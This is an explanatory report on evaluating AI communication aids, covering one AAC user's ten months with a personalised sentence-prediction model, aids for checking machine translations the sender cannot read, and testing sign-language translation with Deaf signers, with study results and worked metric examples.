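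His own conversation was harder to decode. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53.3% as exactly right at once, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so were wrong. He was strict, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error, and he often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect result less likely. Even so, some errors were fluent, such as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he marked as only mostly correct.

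The screen let him correct each sentence and rate it before deciding whether the device should say it aloud. This order is worth copying in any predictive device because the user sees the guess before anyone hears it.

### Ten months with one user

The fullest account of living with sentence prediction comes from one person, Tobias Weinberg, a Cornell Tech researcher who has used AAC full time for more than a decade. He types on his phone in large letters and shows people the screen. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when he trained a language model on his own conversations and used it every day. The paper is an autoethnography, a systematic study of the researcher's own experience.

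For seven months, Weinberg typed his face-to-face conversations into an app that stored his side of them. This produced 19,764 messages averaging 8.5 words. The team removed those he did not want to disclose, and an offensive-language filter removed 269 more. They then spent about $120 training GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, to continue a message from its opening words.

For the next three months, whenever he finished a word, the app could show a continuation in grey after the cursor. He could tap to accept it up to any word, keep typing to make it disappear, or turn suggestions off with a button at the top. The model received only the message he was typing, not the conversation before it, because the team had found no reliable way to detect where a new conversation began.

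Weinberg accepted a suggestion in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. In those messages he accepted an average of 7.5 suggested words, though most often just one and at most 55. In 114 of the 153 he accepted every word the app had offered. He averaged 41.7 words a minute in messages with suggestions and 31.4 in those without, but his speed varied greatly between messages, and he may have accepted suggestions mostly in sentences that were easy to write anyway. In his diary he rated the suggestions 3.61 out of 5 for helpfulness and his control over his voice 3.94.

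The model did best with things he had said many times before. While explaining his work during a visit to a technology company's research lab, he accepted nine suggestions in full, totaling 74 words. The model could also switch between English and Argentine Spanish mid-sentence, as he does. In one message to a Venezuelan acquaintance, he typed only eight of the 25 words.

The model did worst when the topic was specialised or changed quickly. While he helped a friend debug code, it suggested made-up or irrelevant steps in 66 of 68 messages. He rejected 738 suggestions in that session and accepted two, which together gave him five words. In just over two hours at an airport, late for a flight, he typed 134 words and rejected all 130 suggestions. Without his friend's latest question about the code as input, a model can base its suggestions on little except what he usually says.

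A device can also supply part of a message's content even when the user approves the suggestion. When Weinberg was describing a study of a person with cerebral palsy, the model suggested adding "and later analyzed the themes in the responses." He accepted this because it was accurate and useful, although he had not initially intended to say it. He was free to refuse, and people also pick up ideas from one another in conversation, but the log would not show whether he already had the phrase in mind.

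Over time he noticed a pull towards familiar topics and vocabulary. On routine days, suggestions sometimes steered the conversation towards ideas he was not trying to introduce. This is hard to detect from individual messages, since he may be willing to say each one, but the range of what he talked about would gradually narrow.

The training data had already narrowed what the model would suggest. He knew the app was recording him, so he swore less and left out gossip and dark jokes. Once, he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. He also chose to keep profanity and dark humour out of the training data because he did not trust the model to use them at the right moment. This helped him stay in control, but the model learned from a politer version of his speech and was less likely to suggest the jokes he makes with friends.

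The model suggested personal details in the wrong places. When he began telling someone his family history, it filled in facts he had mentioned only once or twice in seven months. It suggested his religious background when he was introducing himself in an academic setting and chatting with a labmate about the weekend. People read his screen as he types, so they could see these suggestions even if he never accepted them. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

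### What one user can show

Weinberg's 2.3% acceptance rate is not a guide to how often other people would accept suggestions, and the paper does not claim that his experience is typical. He is literate, types on a full phone keyboard and helped to design the app. At 31 words a minute, he can retype ten words in about 20 seconds, so it is practical for him to refuse almost every suggestion. Someone who writes at two words a minute might accept far more suggestions from the same model, including more that did not match what they meant.

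The failures are more informative. Steering, self-censorship and leaks of private information occurred even though he had trained the model on his own words, could read every suggestion and could dismiss it by continuing to type. A user who reads slowly or cannot easily dismiss a suggestion has less protection against all three. One case cannot show how common these failures are, but it does show that training on the user's own speech doesn't prevent them.

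Other AAC users worried that AI-written replies would make them look lazy or inauthentic, according to research by Valencia and colleagues that Weinberg and colleagues cite. Some users willingly trade control for speed, but others in an earlier study by Weinberg's group feared that the AI would change how they saw themselves. In a wider consultation, users and practitioners worried about voices becoming alike and about devices that listen to their surroundings. These views differ too much to support one default setting for everyone.

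### Design choices

Shorter suggestions are easier to check. In the SpeakFaster study, the first participant with ALS took about five to seven seconds to choose a replacement word and 13 to 21 seconds to choose a whole sentence. But single words save less typing, and for someone at two words a minute, the extra typing can make a comment arrive too late. A sensible design offers sentences for routine requests and single words where the exact wording matters, and lets the user switch between them.

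Partial acceptance makes long suggestions safer. Weinberg could take the first four words of a suggestion and type the rest himself. But this method keeps only the opening words, so it can't fix a sentence whose second word is wrong. SpeakFaster's word replacement can fix that sentence, and a device could offer both features.

If the device shows several options, they should differ in meaning. Suppose it shows three sentences at a time and gives "I'm tired" a probability of 35%, "I'm so tired" 25%, "I'm really tired" 15%, "I'm thirsty" 10% and "I'm cold" 5%. The three most likely sentences all mean that the user is tired, and together they cover 75% of the probability. Showing one sentence for each meaning would cover 90% and let a thirsty user say so with one selection. A tired user would lose the choice of emphasis, but the device could offer it in a second step.

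A "none of these" button gives the user an easy way to refuse and helps the device work out what they meant. In the bingo example, bed has a probability of 75% and bingo 25% after one selection. Suppose the device then shows "I'm ready for bed", and the man would press "none of these" 95% of the time if that sentence was wrong and 5% of the time, by mistake, if it was right. If he presses it, bingo's probability rises from 25% to 86%. Two more letters would have raised it only to 75%. The device should then offer something different and never just reword the rejected sentence.

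Users need to be able to turn prediction off themselves, with the same switch or eye movement they use for everything else. Weinberg turned it off himself on a camping trip, when a weak phone signal made the suggestions arrive too late to help. Recording needs a separate control. The man in Card and colleagues' study had a privacy mode in which the device worked as usual but saved nothing. Weinberg had no such mode, so he had to change apps to complain about his neighbour.

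Devices also affect tone. *Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which AAC users said that their synthetic speech had suggested emotions they did not feel. Some typed "I am angry" before a sentence, and typing those three words takes 18 seconds at ten words a minute. An early system read the user's face to choose among three expressive voices, but users preferred to choose for themselves. Xu and colleagues' own app, Speak Ease, takes the tone and the conversation partner as inputs. A tone button takes one selection and leaves the choice to the user, who knows whether a remark is meant as a joke.

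Keeping suggestions private requires a screen that only the user can see. Weinberg shows people his phone as he types, which lets them reply sooner. Hiding the screen would remove that benefit, but a second display showing only the words he has accepted would keep most of it.

### Why acceptance rate misleads

Manufacturers can easily count how often users accept suggestions, and a high rate looks like success, but the rate depends heavily on what they count. Weinberg accepted suggestions in 2.3% of his messages, but when he did, he took every word offered 75% of the time. A suggestion could appear after almost every word he typed, so the team did not track rejections overall. The acceptance rate per suggestion would have been far lower than either figure.

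The effort of rejecting a suggestion also distorts the acceptance rate. If a device makes 100 suggestions, of which 40 are right, 30 are nearly right and 30 are plainly wrong, a fast typist might accept the 40 and retype the rest. A user who types two words a minute might accept the 30 near misses as well. The acceptance rate would be 40% for the first user and 70% for the second. The device would appear to serve the second user better, even though 30 of the 70 messages that user accepted were not quite what they meant.

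In Card and colleagues' study, the man corrected 12.9% of his sentences, so counting every uncorrected sentence as accepted would give an acceptance rate of 87%. But he rated only 53.3% as right without correction. About a third of all his sentences were therefore imperfect and left uncorrected, though he may have repeated some of them or explained himself in the next sentence.

Devices that learn from accepted sentences can make this worse. If the man in the bingo example is too tired to correct "bed", the device counts that as another evening when he wanted to go to bed. After a few such evenings, it assigns "bingo" almost no prior probability, which makes the word harder to say than before. Card and colleagues avoided this by training the decoder only on prompted sentences and sentences the user had confirmed as correct.

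Acceptance counts also leave out harm from suggestions that the user never accepts, such as a private detail that a friend reads on the screen. Weinberg found the suggestions moderately helpful while ignoring nearly all of them, so a low acceptance rate does not necessarily mean the suggestions failed.

### Measuring whether the user stayed in charge

Frisch and colleagues propose using several measures together, since a high typing speed can hide a loss of control. They point out that word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, counts word changes regardless of meaning. Suppose a user means "I can't take it today". If the device says "I can take it today", the meaning is reversed, but the error rate is only 20% because one word in five is wrong. If it says "I won't be able to take that today", the meaning is preserved, but the error rate is 100% because the sentence differs from the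 five-word original by five word changes.

A language model or a human judge can compare meanings instead, but only if someone knows what the user intended. An evaluator can set the content in advance for a test, as in the card test of authorship, but in daily life only the user knows what they meant. Each measure therefore compensates for a weakness in another.

| Measure | What the evaluator records | What it can miss |
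|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | How closely the message matches a known intention | Ordinary conversation, where nobody else knows the intention |
| Correction rate | How often the user edits a suggestion, and how often they let a near miss stand | Errors the user didn't notice |
| Review of logs | The user's later ratings of accuracy and control | Conversations the user kept private or no longer remembers |
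| Task success | Whether the listener did or understood what the user wanted | Wrong tone, or an added idea that did no practical harm |
| Effort | Selections, time, and the user's own rating of the workload | A wrong message that was easy to send |

Frisch and colleagues recommend measuring effort by counting physical actions, such as switch presses, and using questionnaires about mental workload. They recommend assessing conversation by measuring the delay before the user gets a turn and interviewing conversation partners about whether the timing felt natural. They also suggest diary studies, because a single session cannot show how needs change with fatigue or illness.

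Reviewing logs is tiring, so an evaluator should ask the user to review as little as possible. One workable plan is to pick 30 accepted suggestions at random each week, leaving out anything from privacy mode, and ask the user to mark each with a single selection as "what I meant", "close enough" or "not what I meant". The man in Card and colleagues' study rated his sentences with single selections for many months and said he selected the wrong rating less than 1% of the time, although he had an added incentive because his ratings improved the decoder.

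The user should also spend some days with prediction off, so that the evaluator can compare topics, message length and effort with and without it. If the user often rates messages "not what I meant", the evaluator can shorten the suggestions, make the options more distinct or reduce the weight of the prior, and then repeat the ratings. If "close enough" is the most common rating, the user should decide whether that is acceptable, since they may prefer a quick approximate remark to an exact one five minutes later.

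## Checking a translation you cannot read

A source-side user cannot read the output at all, unlike an AAC user choosing among suggested sentences. A doctor who writes discharge instructions in English and has software translate them into Spanish must decide whether to give the patient a page the doctor cannot read. Four kinds of software aid are meant to help by giving the doctor information besides the translation, but some require the doctor to take much more on trust than others.

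### Four aids applied to one sentence

Suppose the doctor writes, "Take one tablet twice a day, and do not drive after taking it." The software produces "Tome una tableta dos veces al día y no conduzca antes de tomarla." The dose is right, but "antes" means "before", so the patient reads that they should not drive until they have taken the tablet. This example and the outputs below are invented to show how each aid works.

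Error spans are coloured marks that quality estimation software puts on words that look wrong. The software compares the original with the translation and has no correct version to consult. Here it might mark "antes" as a critical error. The doctor learns that one word may be wrong, but not what the word means or what should replace it. If the software marks nothing, the doctor cannot tell whether the translation is good or the software missed an error.

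A language model can write a short assessment in English instead. A correct one might read, "The dose is right, but 'antes' means 'before', which reverses the warning about driving." A mistaken one might read, "The translation is accurate and keeps both the dose and the warning." The doctor can act on either assessment immediately, but can't tell from the screen whether it is correct.

Back-translation translates the Spanish back into English: "Take one tablet twice a day and do not drive before taking it." The doctor compares this with the original English and has to notice that "after" has become "before". That is easy in one short sentence and harder on a two-page sheet.

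A question table compares the original with the back-translation one fact at a time. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a way to build one automatically. A language model lists the facts in the original, and a small classifier discards any that contradict the original. Another model writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Software then compares the answers.

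| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should you take each time? | One | One |
| How often should you take them? | Twice a day | Twice a day |
| When should you not drive? | After taking a tablet | Before taking a tablet |

The error appears in the table only because the last question asked about time. If it had asked "What should you not do?", the answer might have been "Drive" in both columns. An example from AskQE shows the same weakness. The original said that public transit cards required real-name registration, and the Spanish translation said they also required an address. When asked whether real-name registration was mandatory, the model answered "Yes" from both texts. The address appeared only when another question asked what was mandatory.

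AskQE can also reduce the table to a score. If aᵢ is the answer to question i from the original, bᵢ is the answer from the back-translation, and N is the number of questions, then

score = (1/N) × Σ D(aᵢ, bᵢ),

where D measures how similar two answers are. One choice for D is F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. "Wash your hands" and "Clean your hands" share two words out of six in total, so F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. "High blood pressure" and "very high blood pressure" share three words out of seven, so F1 is 6/7, or 0.86. The score therefore treats a harmless synonym as a bigger problem than a change in how ill the patient is. A doctor who read the two rows would probably rank them the other way round.

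Ki and colleagues acknowledge that AskQE has trouble with changes of intensity and with small added details. They also tested it on medical texts in which professional translators had marked real errors. Translations with a critical error had an average F1 score of 0.688, only slightly below the 0.736 for translations with no error worse than "neutral". In a simulation with no human users, decisions to accept or reject translations based on this score matched the translators' markings 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a score that compared the original directly with the back-translation. The score is useful for sorting many messages, but the doctor should still see the rows.

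### What people did with the aids

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared all four aids with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 English sentences from COVID-19 announcements with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed bilingual review. Five bilingual annotators had already judged the translations, and half of the 20 were unsafe to share.

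Participants decided first without help and then again with one randomly assigned aid. The researchers excluded one person who failed both attention checks, leaving 18 people for each aid. Over-reliance in this study is the share of all decisions that participants changed from right to wrong after seeing the aid.

| Aid | Correct before the aid | Correct with the aid | Safe translations approved with the aid | Unsafe translations rejected with the aid | Over-reliance |
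|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error spans | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| Written assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

Every aid except error spans improved accuracy by more than chance would explain. People with question tables ended up significantly more accurate than those with error spans or written assessments, but not those with back-translation. The question-table group finished 11.8 points ahead of the error-span group, but it was already 6.6 points ahead before anyone saw an aid. Back-translation improved accuracy the most, by 11.3 points, compared with 10.6 for question tables. The results favour these two aids, which let people compare content in English, but don't show which is better.

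For a deployer worried about harm, the share of unsafe translations rejected matters most, and that share was low in every condition. Without aid, participants rejected 50.9% of the unsafe translations and approved 73.3% of the safe ones. With question tables, they still approved nearly a third of the unsafe ones. Written assessments led participants to reject almost as many unsafe translations as question tables did, but scored lower overall because they also led participants to reject safe ones.

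The over-reliance figures need the same care because they combine two kinds of error. With written assessments, participants changed 48 of 360 decisions from right to wrong. In 31 of those changes they rejected a safe translation, and in the other 17 they approved an unsafe one that they had at first rejected. The second, dangerous kind of error happened 16 times with error spans, 16 times with back-translation and 12 times with question tables, so the aids differ less on it than the overall rates suggest. A clinic with a translator on call might accept the additional rejections of safe translations that written assessments produce.

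A more common failure was approving an unsafe translation and sticking to that decision after seeing the aid. This happened 66 times with error spans, 52 with back-translation, 44 with question tables and 40 with written assessments. An aid can fail this way even when nobody misreads it, because people look at it and see no reason to change their minds.

Users' opinions of the aids reflected little of this. Participants rated written assessments, back-translation and question tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, although final accuracy with these aids differed by up to seven points. Participants given error spans did notice the problem with them. One complained of not knowing "what the highlighted translated words mean", and this group reported the highest mental burden.

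The unsafe translations contained artificial errors, which a language model had introduced into correct translations, mostly by reversing a statement or swapping a word for its opposite. These may be easier to notice than a subtly wrong medical term. The study also covered only one language pair, in which an English reader can recognise numbers and many familiar-looking words. The same reader would recognise much less in Chinese. Llama-3 70B wrote the assessments and questions, and it is far behind current models, so a newer one would probably write more accurate assessments. Whether people would then reject more of the unsafe translations needs a separate test.

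### Earlier studies of back-translation

Two earlier user studies seem to disagree about back-translation. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers wrote messages for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel, and software translated them into Czech or Estonian. Participants could reword a message until they were satisfied. Seeing a back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers of Czech and Estonian did not rate the resulting translations significantly higher.

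The study also tested error marks on the English words, which would have addressed the complaint about unreadable Spanish. The marks still didn't help, and the software that placed them was poor at finding mistranslated words. Suggested paraphrases made users more confident but slightly lowered the quality of the translations. Feedback in a language the user can read is therefore not enough if it is unreliable.

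Most of the translations were already good, with an average rating of 4.19 out of 5. That left little room for improvement, and much of the added confidence may have been justified. Participants were trying to produce a good message, and the study did not measure how well they could recognise a dangerous one.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested that more directly in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions into Chinese, deliberately including many that were likely to be mistranslated. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was accurate and how much harm it could do. Then 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. Thirty-five of them saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw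 a quality label with three grades, from "consistent" with the original to preserving "only some" of its meaning.

The researchers scored the decisions by confidence-weighted accuracy, which rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones. Quality labels raised the score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6. On the dangerous sentences, however, back-translation helped more than quality labels.

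| English sentence (shortened) | Possible harm from the Chinese | Rejected with back-translation | Rejected with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy with breakthrough seizures; resume two drugs, plus a week of clonazepam | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start doxycycline twice a day and Keflex four times a day | High | 94% | 53% |
| The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
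| Avoid NSAIDs and aspirin for pain | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels help explain the difference. Of the nine translations that could have caused moderate or worse harm, the software gave two the top grade and five the middle one. A single grade for overall quality can stay high when one word is badly wrong. Back-translation shows the words, so a physician who reads something absurd about a knee knows not to send the translation. But the physicians who saw quality labels did better on accurate translations, so back-translation had led people to reject some good ones or approve them with less confidence.

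The difference in translation quality helps reconcile the two studies. Zouhar and colleagues' participants mostly saw good translations come back as good English, which reassured them. Mehandru and colleagues' physicians saw many bad translations and rated their confidence in the tool at only 1.6 out of 5, although it had helped them catch the worst errors. Back-translation exposes an error in the foreign text only if the English that comes back is visibly wrong. In the case of the aspirin sentence, the error may have come back as correct English.

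### How back-translation hides errors and invents them

Back-translation can completely hide an error when a word has two meanings. Suppose a nurse writes, "Call us if there is discharge from the wound." The software might choose "alta", the Spanish word for discharge from hospital. Translated back, "alta" can become "discharge" again, and the nurse sees the original sentence word for word. A question table would not help, because its second column comes from the same back-translation, so both columns would show "discharge from the wound".

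An untranslated word can cause the same problem. If software leaves the English "once" in the instruction "one tablet once a day", a Spanish reader may read it as "eleven", which is what "once" means in Spanish. A back-translation that copies the word unchanged will look perfect. Software can also replace an unusual phrase with the usual wording for such texts, as when Oksanen's model turned "should" back into "must". Some differences have no English equivalent. Spanish has a formal and an informal "you", so a translation that is rude to an elderly patient can come back as polite English.

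In AskQE, Ki and colleagues estimated how often back-translation hides an error. They planted critical errors in translations from English into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese, translated the results back with Google Translate, and asked GPT-4 whether each error was still visible. GPT-4 judged that it was in about 88% of cases where the error added something, 87% where it left something out, and 90% where it changed the meaning. Back-translation therefore hid about 10% to 13% of the critical errors, depending on the type. Google Translate had not made these errors itself. A system that translates its own output back could hide more, since it may confuse the same two meanings in both directions.

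Back-translation can also make a correct translation look wrong. Suppose a doctor writes to a patient's daughter, "Your mother has a chest infection. She should take her tablets with food." A natural Spanish version of the second sentence is "Debe tomar sus tabletas con comida", which leaves out "she" because the reader knows who is meant. Translated back without the sentence before it, this can become "You should take your tablets with food." The doctor thinks the Spanish tells the daughter to take the tablets, and rejects a translation that she would have understood.

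Translating the whole letter back at once would probably restore "she", but it would also give the software more context, which it could use to guess the intended meaning and hide a real error. Checking one sentence at a time exposes more errors but also produces more false alarms.

Rewording can fix a mistranslation, but it can do harm if the user is responding to a false alarm. Zouhar and colleagues describe a participant who wrote, "I teach my son English", which the software translated into Czech as a statement that he was teaching his son, an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. Another participant asked which documents to bring if an ID "has expired", and the software translated this correctly. When the participant changed the phrase to "is out of date", the Czech had a grammatical error and described the ID as obsolete.

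### When the user only receives the translation

None of this helps a target-side user. A patient who reads only Spanish and receives a Spanish sheet can't read an English back-translation. Translating that English into Spanish again would give the patient two Spanish texts to compare, but both would derive from the same sheet. If the sheet says "before" where the doctor wrote "after", both texts will probably say "before".

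Reading a translation carefully does not make up for being unable to read the original either. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Visitors read short Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched each message. In one message, the writer said in Spanish that they had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched the picture of a decorated floor. The English translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested the other picture, a wall of sticky notes.

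Visitors with good Spanish noticed the errors. The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish did not reliably notice any kind of error, including clumsy English that other English speakers had spotted in advance checks. Misleading translations led them to the wrong picture more often, and their confidence did not fall. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such users rely on a bad translation, even when they are not convinced it is right, because they don't know what else to do. A notice such as "this translation may contain errors" gives them no way to act on it.

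Ki and colleagues suggest changes the aids would need for these users but did not test them. Error spans become more useful because a patient who sees "antes" marked knows the word and can ask about it. A written assessment has to be in the patient's language. A question table needs a second text that the patient can read and that does not come from the first.

A different system can produce that text by translating the original into Spanish again. Software can then work out from each Spanish version when the patient should not drive. If one answer is "before taking a tablet" and the other is "after", the patient still doesn't know which is right, but knows what to ask the pharmacist. If both systems make the same mistake, the answers agree and the error goes undetected.

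The doctor can check the translation more easily than the patient, because the doctor can read the original and run a back-translation before the sheet leaves the clinic. Printing the English beside the Spanish also lets a pharmacist or interpreter compare them later. In conversation, the doctor can ask patients to explain an instruction in their own words. This method, called teach-back, tests what they understood, regardless of what the text said.

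### What a check does to 1,000 messages

The protection a check gives depends on how common errors are. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 translated messages, and 50 of them contain critical errors, meaning errors that could change what someone does and cause harm. Suppose also that a check catches 65% of those 50 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 950. The check's rates are assumed for illustration, but they are close to what Ki and colleagues measured for back-translation.

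The check catches about 33 of the 50 bad messages and misses about 17. It also flags 190 of the 950 good ones. That leaves 760 good messages and about 17 bad ones that pass, so about 2.3% of the messages that pass are wrong. In general, if e is the share of messages with critical errors, c the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of good messages that it wrongly flags, the share of passed messages that are wrong is

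e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

The check cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.3%, but someone has to deal with about 222 flagged messages, of which only one in seven is wrong. With so many false flags, staff may start to ignore them, and the check will then catch fewer than 65% of the errors.

Error rates vary by language. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 study of discharge instructions in which 2% of Google Translate's sentences in Spanish and 8% in Chinese carried a risk of significant harm. With the same assumed check, 0.9% of passed sentences are wrong at a 2% error rate and 3.7% at an 8% error rate. The share of flagged sentences that are actually wrong rises from only 6% to 22%. Software has improved since 2019, but unevenly. Briva-Iglesias describes a 2025 comparison of discharge instructions in Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali in which AI translation was comparable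 to professional translation only in Spanish.

Error rates per sentence can also make a document look safer than it is. If 2% of sentences contain a harmful error and errors are independent, a 20-sentence sheet has a 33% chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult sheets, which would make the true figure lower, but a clinic should still count errors by the sheet as well as by the sentence.

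Ki and colleagues' detection rates come from a test in which half the translations were unsafe. A doctor who meets an error in one message in 20 will probably read the back-translations less attentively than someone who finds one in every second message. A clinic can measure how many errors its staff catch by adding known errors to a practice set at a realistic rate.

Repeated rewording weakens a check further, so the check needs a limit on attempts. Suppose the software always mistranslates a certain drug instruction, and the check has an independent 65% chance of catching the error on each attempt. If the doctor keeps rewording until a version passes, the chance that a wrong version has passed is 35% after one attempt, 58% after two and 73% after three.

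### A procedure for the sender

The proposed procedure below is based on these results, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It suits someone who is sending a written message in a language they cannot read and has a few minutes to check it.

1. Write short sentences with one instruction in each. Use digits for doses and times, name people instead of writing "he" or "she", and replace words that have two meanings. "Fluid or pus from the wound" is safer than "discharge".
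2. Translate each sentence back with a system from a different developer. Don't give it the original, because a language model that has the original in front of it can reproduce the wording instead of translating.
3. Before rereading the original, answer four questions from the back-translation alone: how much, when and for how long, what the person must not do, and who the instruction is for. Then compare the answers with the original.
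4. If an answer differs, reword that sentence once, translate it again and repeat the check.
5. If an answer still differs, stop and pass the message to a qualified translator or interpreter, whom the organisation should have named in advance.

Suppose the doctor's first draft to the daughter is, "She should take one of these twice a day for a week and mustn't drive." After step 1, it becomes, "Your mother should take 1 tablet at 8 in the morning and 1 tablet at 8 at night. Your mother should take the tablets for 7 days. Your mother should not drive during those 7 days." The doctor then fills in the answers.

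| Question | From the back-translation | From the original |
|---|---|---|
| How much? | 1 tablet each time | 1 tablet each time |
| When, and for how long? | 8 in the morning and 8 at night, for 7 days | 8 in the morning and 8 at night, for 7 days |
| What must she not do? | Drive after those 7 days | Drive during those 7 days |
| Who is it for? | Your mother | Your mother |

The doctor rewrites the last sentence as "Your mother should not drive while she is taking the tablets." If the new back-translation still applies the warning only to the time afterwards, the doctor stops and calls the translator. If it matches, the doctor can send the message, although back-translation may miss roughly one critical error in ten. That risk is too high for an instruction that could seriously injure the patient if it were wrong, so a message containing one should go to the translator even when all four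 answers agree.

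## Testing sign-language translation with Deaf signers

Some systems sign messages through an animated figure called a signing avatar. A doctor who cannot read Spanish can check a Spanish sheet by copying it into a second translator, but signing has no everyday written form, so a doctor who does not sign cannot check an avatar this way. Software can try to recognise the avatar's signing and translate it back into English, but it may ignore the same facial grammar that the avatar left out and so miss the error. Deaf signers therefore have to do most of the checking before release.

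### What the system has to carry

Researchers often write signs as glosses, which are capitalized words from a spoken language. Suppose a nurse wants to ask a patient in American Sign Language (ASL) whether she is allergic to penicillin, and the hand signs are YOU ALLERGIC PENICILLIN. Raised eyebrows make this a question. With a headshake, the same signs mean that the patient is not allergic, and with a neutral face they mean that she is. An avatar that moved only its hands would turn the question into a statement. Software that read only the patient's hands would record her as allergic even if she signed ME ALLERGIC PENICILLIN while shaking her head.

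All three versions of the nurse's sentence have the same gloss. Tang and Piper's *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies* (2026) cites a warning from earlier work that glosses, like any translation, lose meaning.

Signers also use the space around them. A signer can place a mother on the left and a daughter on the right, then move the sign GIVE from left to right to show that the mother gives the daughter something. Moving it the other way reverses who gives and who receives. A video clip that starts after the signer has set up the two positions doesn't show who is on which side.

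One reason to test whole messages is that a sentence may be impossible to translate fully without its context. *Reconsidering Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation* (2024) gave fluent Deaf signers ASL clips cut to single sentences. For a third of the clips, the signers felt they could fully translate the sentence only with the surrounding context. Most of the difficulties came from features of sign languages that have no direct equivalent in spoken ones.

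### Two directions, two sets of checks

When software turns signing into text or speech, the Deaf person is the source-side user. Many Deaf signers also read the local written language, so they can compare the text with what they signed. This is a better check than most source-side users have, but it works only if the device displays the text as well as speaking it. The hearing partner can judge only whether the sentence makes sense.

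When software turns text into signing, the Deaf viewer can judge only whether the signing is clear, and the hearing partner can't judge it at all. Showing the original text beside the avatar lets Deaf people who read that language well compare the two. It is less useful to those who depend most on the signing. Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025) note in *Nothing about us without us* that some Deaf people have difficulty with written language because they had too little access to any language as young children.

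Developers also have fewer ways to score a signing avatar than translated text. They can compare the text with a reference text, but *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* (2025) points out that generated signing lacks standard measures, tools and evidence of how well scores match human judgement.

### What systems can do in 2026

Recognising isolated signs is the most limited task. It can support a dictionary in which a learner performs a sign and looks through the possible matches. Tang and Piper suggest that a simplified description of the sign might be enough for this. The learner can see at once if the entry is wrong. A system that passes this test may still fail on eyebrow movements, headshakes and the use of space, because a single dictionary sign rarely needs them.

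Researchers test translation of full sentences mostly on limited topics. One standard collection has 8,257 videos of German weather forecasts from nine interpreters, and another has 20,654 videos of everyday phrases in Chinese Sign Language. *Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading research systems on both. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions about each correct translation, then answered them using only the system's translation. Even on a topic as narrow as the weather, it answered only 65.5% of questions correctly from the best system's translations, and between 52.6% and 56.2% from the other five. On everyday phrases, scores ranged from 11.6% to 61.6%.

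Continuous signing is harder to translate because nobody marks where sentences end. In *ReSCUE*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates its translation every half second. It translates all the signing since the last finished sentence, revises its earlier guess when needed, and finalizes the sentence once a full stop or question mark stays in place. On long videos, it scored within 6% of a comparison system given the correct sentence boundaries, and its text appeared about 1.6 seconds behind the signer.

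The system sometimes finalizes a sentence too early. It can't change that sentence afterwards, and it starts the next one in the middle of the signing. If a signer negates a statement with a headshake at the end, the system could finalize the sentence before the headshake.

Ren and colleagues also tested the system with four signers, two Deaf and two hearing, who recorded videos, and eight hearing volunteers, who read the translations. In a task with short everyday messages, participants rated the new system's quality at 4.3 out of 5, against 3.5 for the better of two older systems. In a second task, the volunteers watched longer videos and answered a multiple-choice question about each as soon as they felt able to. They were right 78.6% of the time with the new system and 83.9% with the same older one, so a deployer who looked only at the ratings would have chosen the system that led to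 more wrong answers. The difference in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance, but the volunteers answered about two seconds sooner with the new system, which may account for some of the extra errors.

These were recorded videos about topics such as weekends and commuting. Open conversation adds interruptions, regional signs and corrections. Atwell and colleagues describe sign-language translation as not yet viable for real-world use.

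### How BLEU can miss a dropped "not"

Most research on sign-language translation reports a score called BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases an output shares with a reference translation. Let p₁ be the share of the output's single words that also appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ the same for runs of two, three and four words. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

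B lowers the score of outputs that are too short. If the output has c words and the reference has r words, with r greater than c, B is exp(1 − r/c). Otherwise B is 1. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The doctor says that you should not drive or drink alcohol while you are taking these tablets", and the system leaves out "not". All 16 words of the output match the reference, as do 14 of its 15 two-word sequences, 12 of 14 three-word sequences and 10 of 13 four-word sequences. The brevity penalty, B, is 0.94, giving a BLEU score of 83 out of 100. A safe translation, "While you are on this medicine, the doctor wants you to avoid driving and alcohol", scores zero in the basic version of BLEU because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

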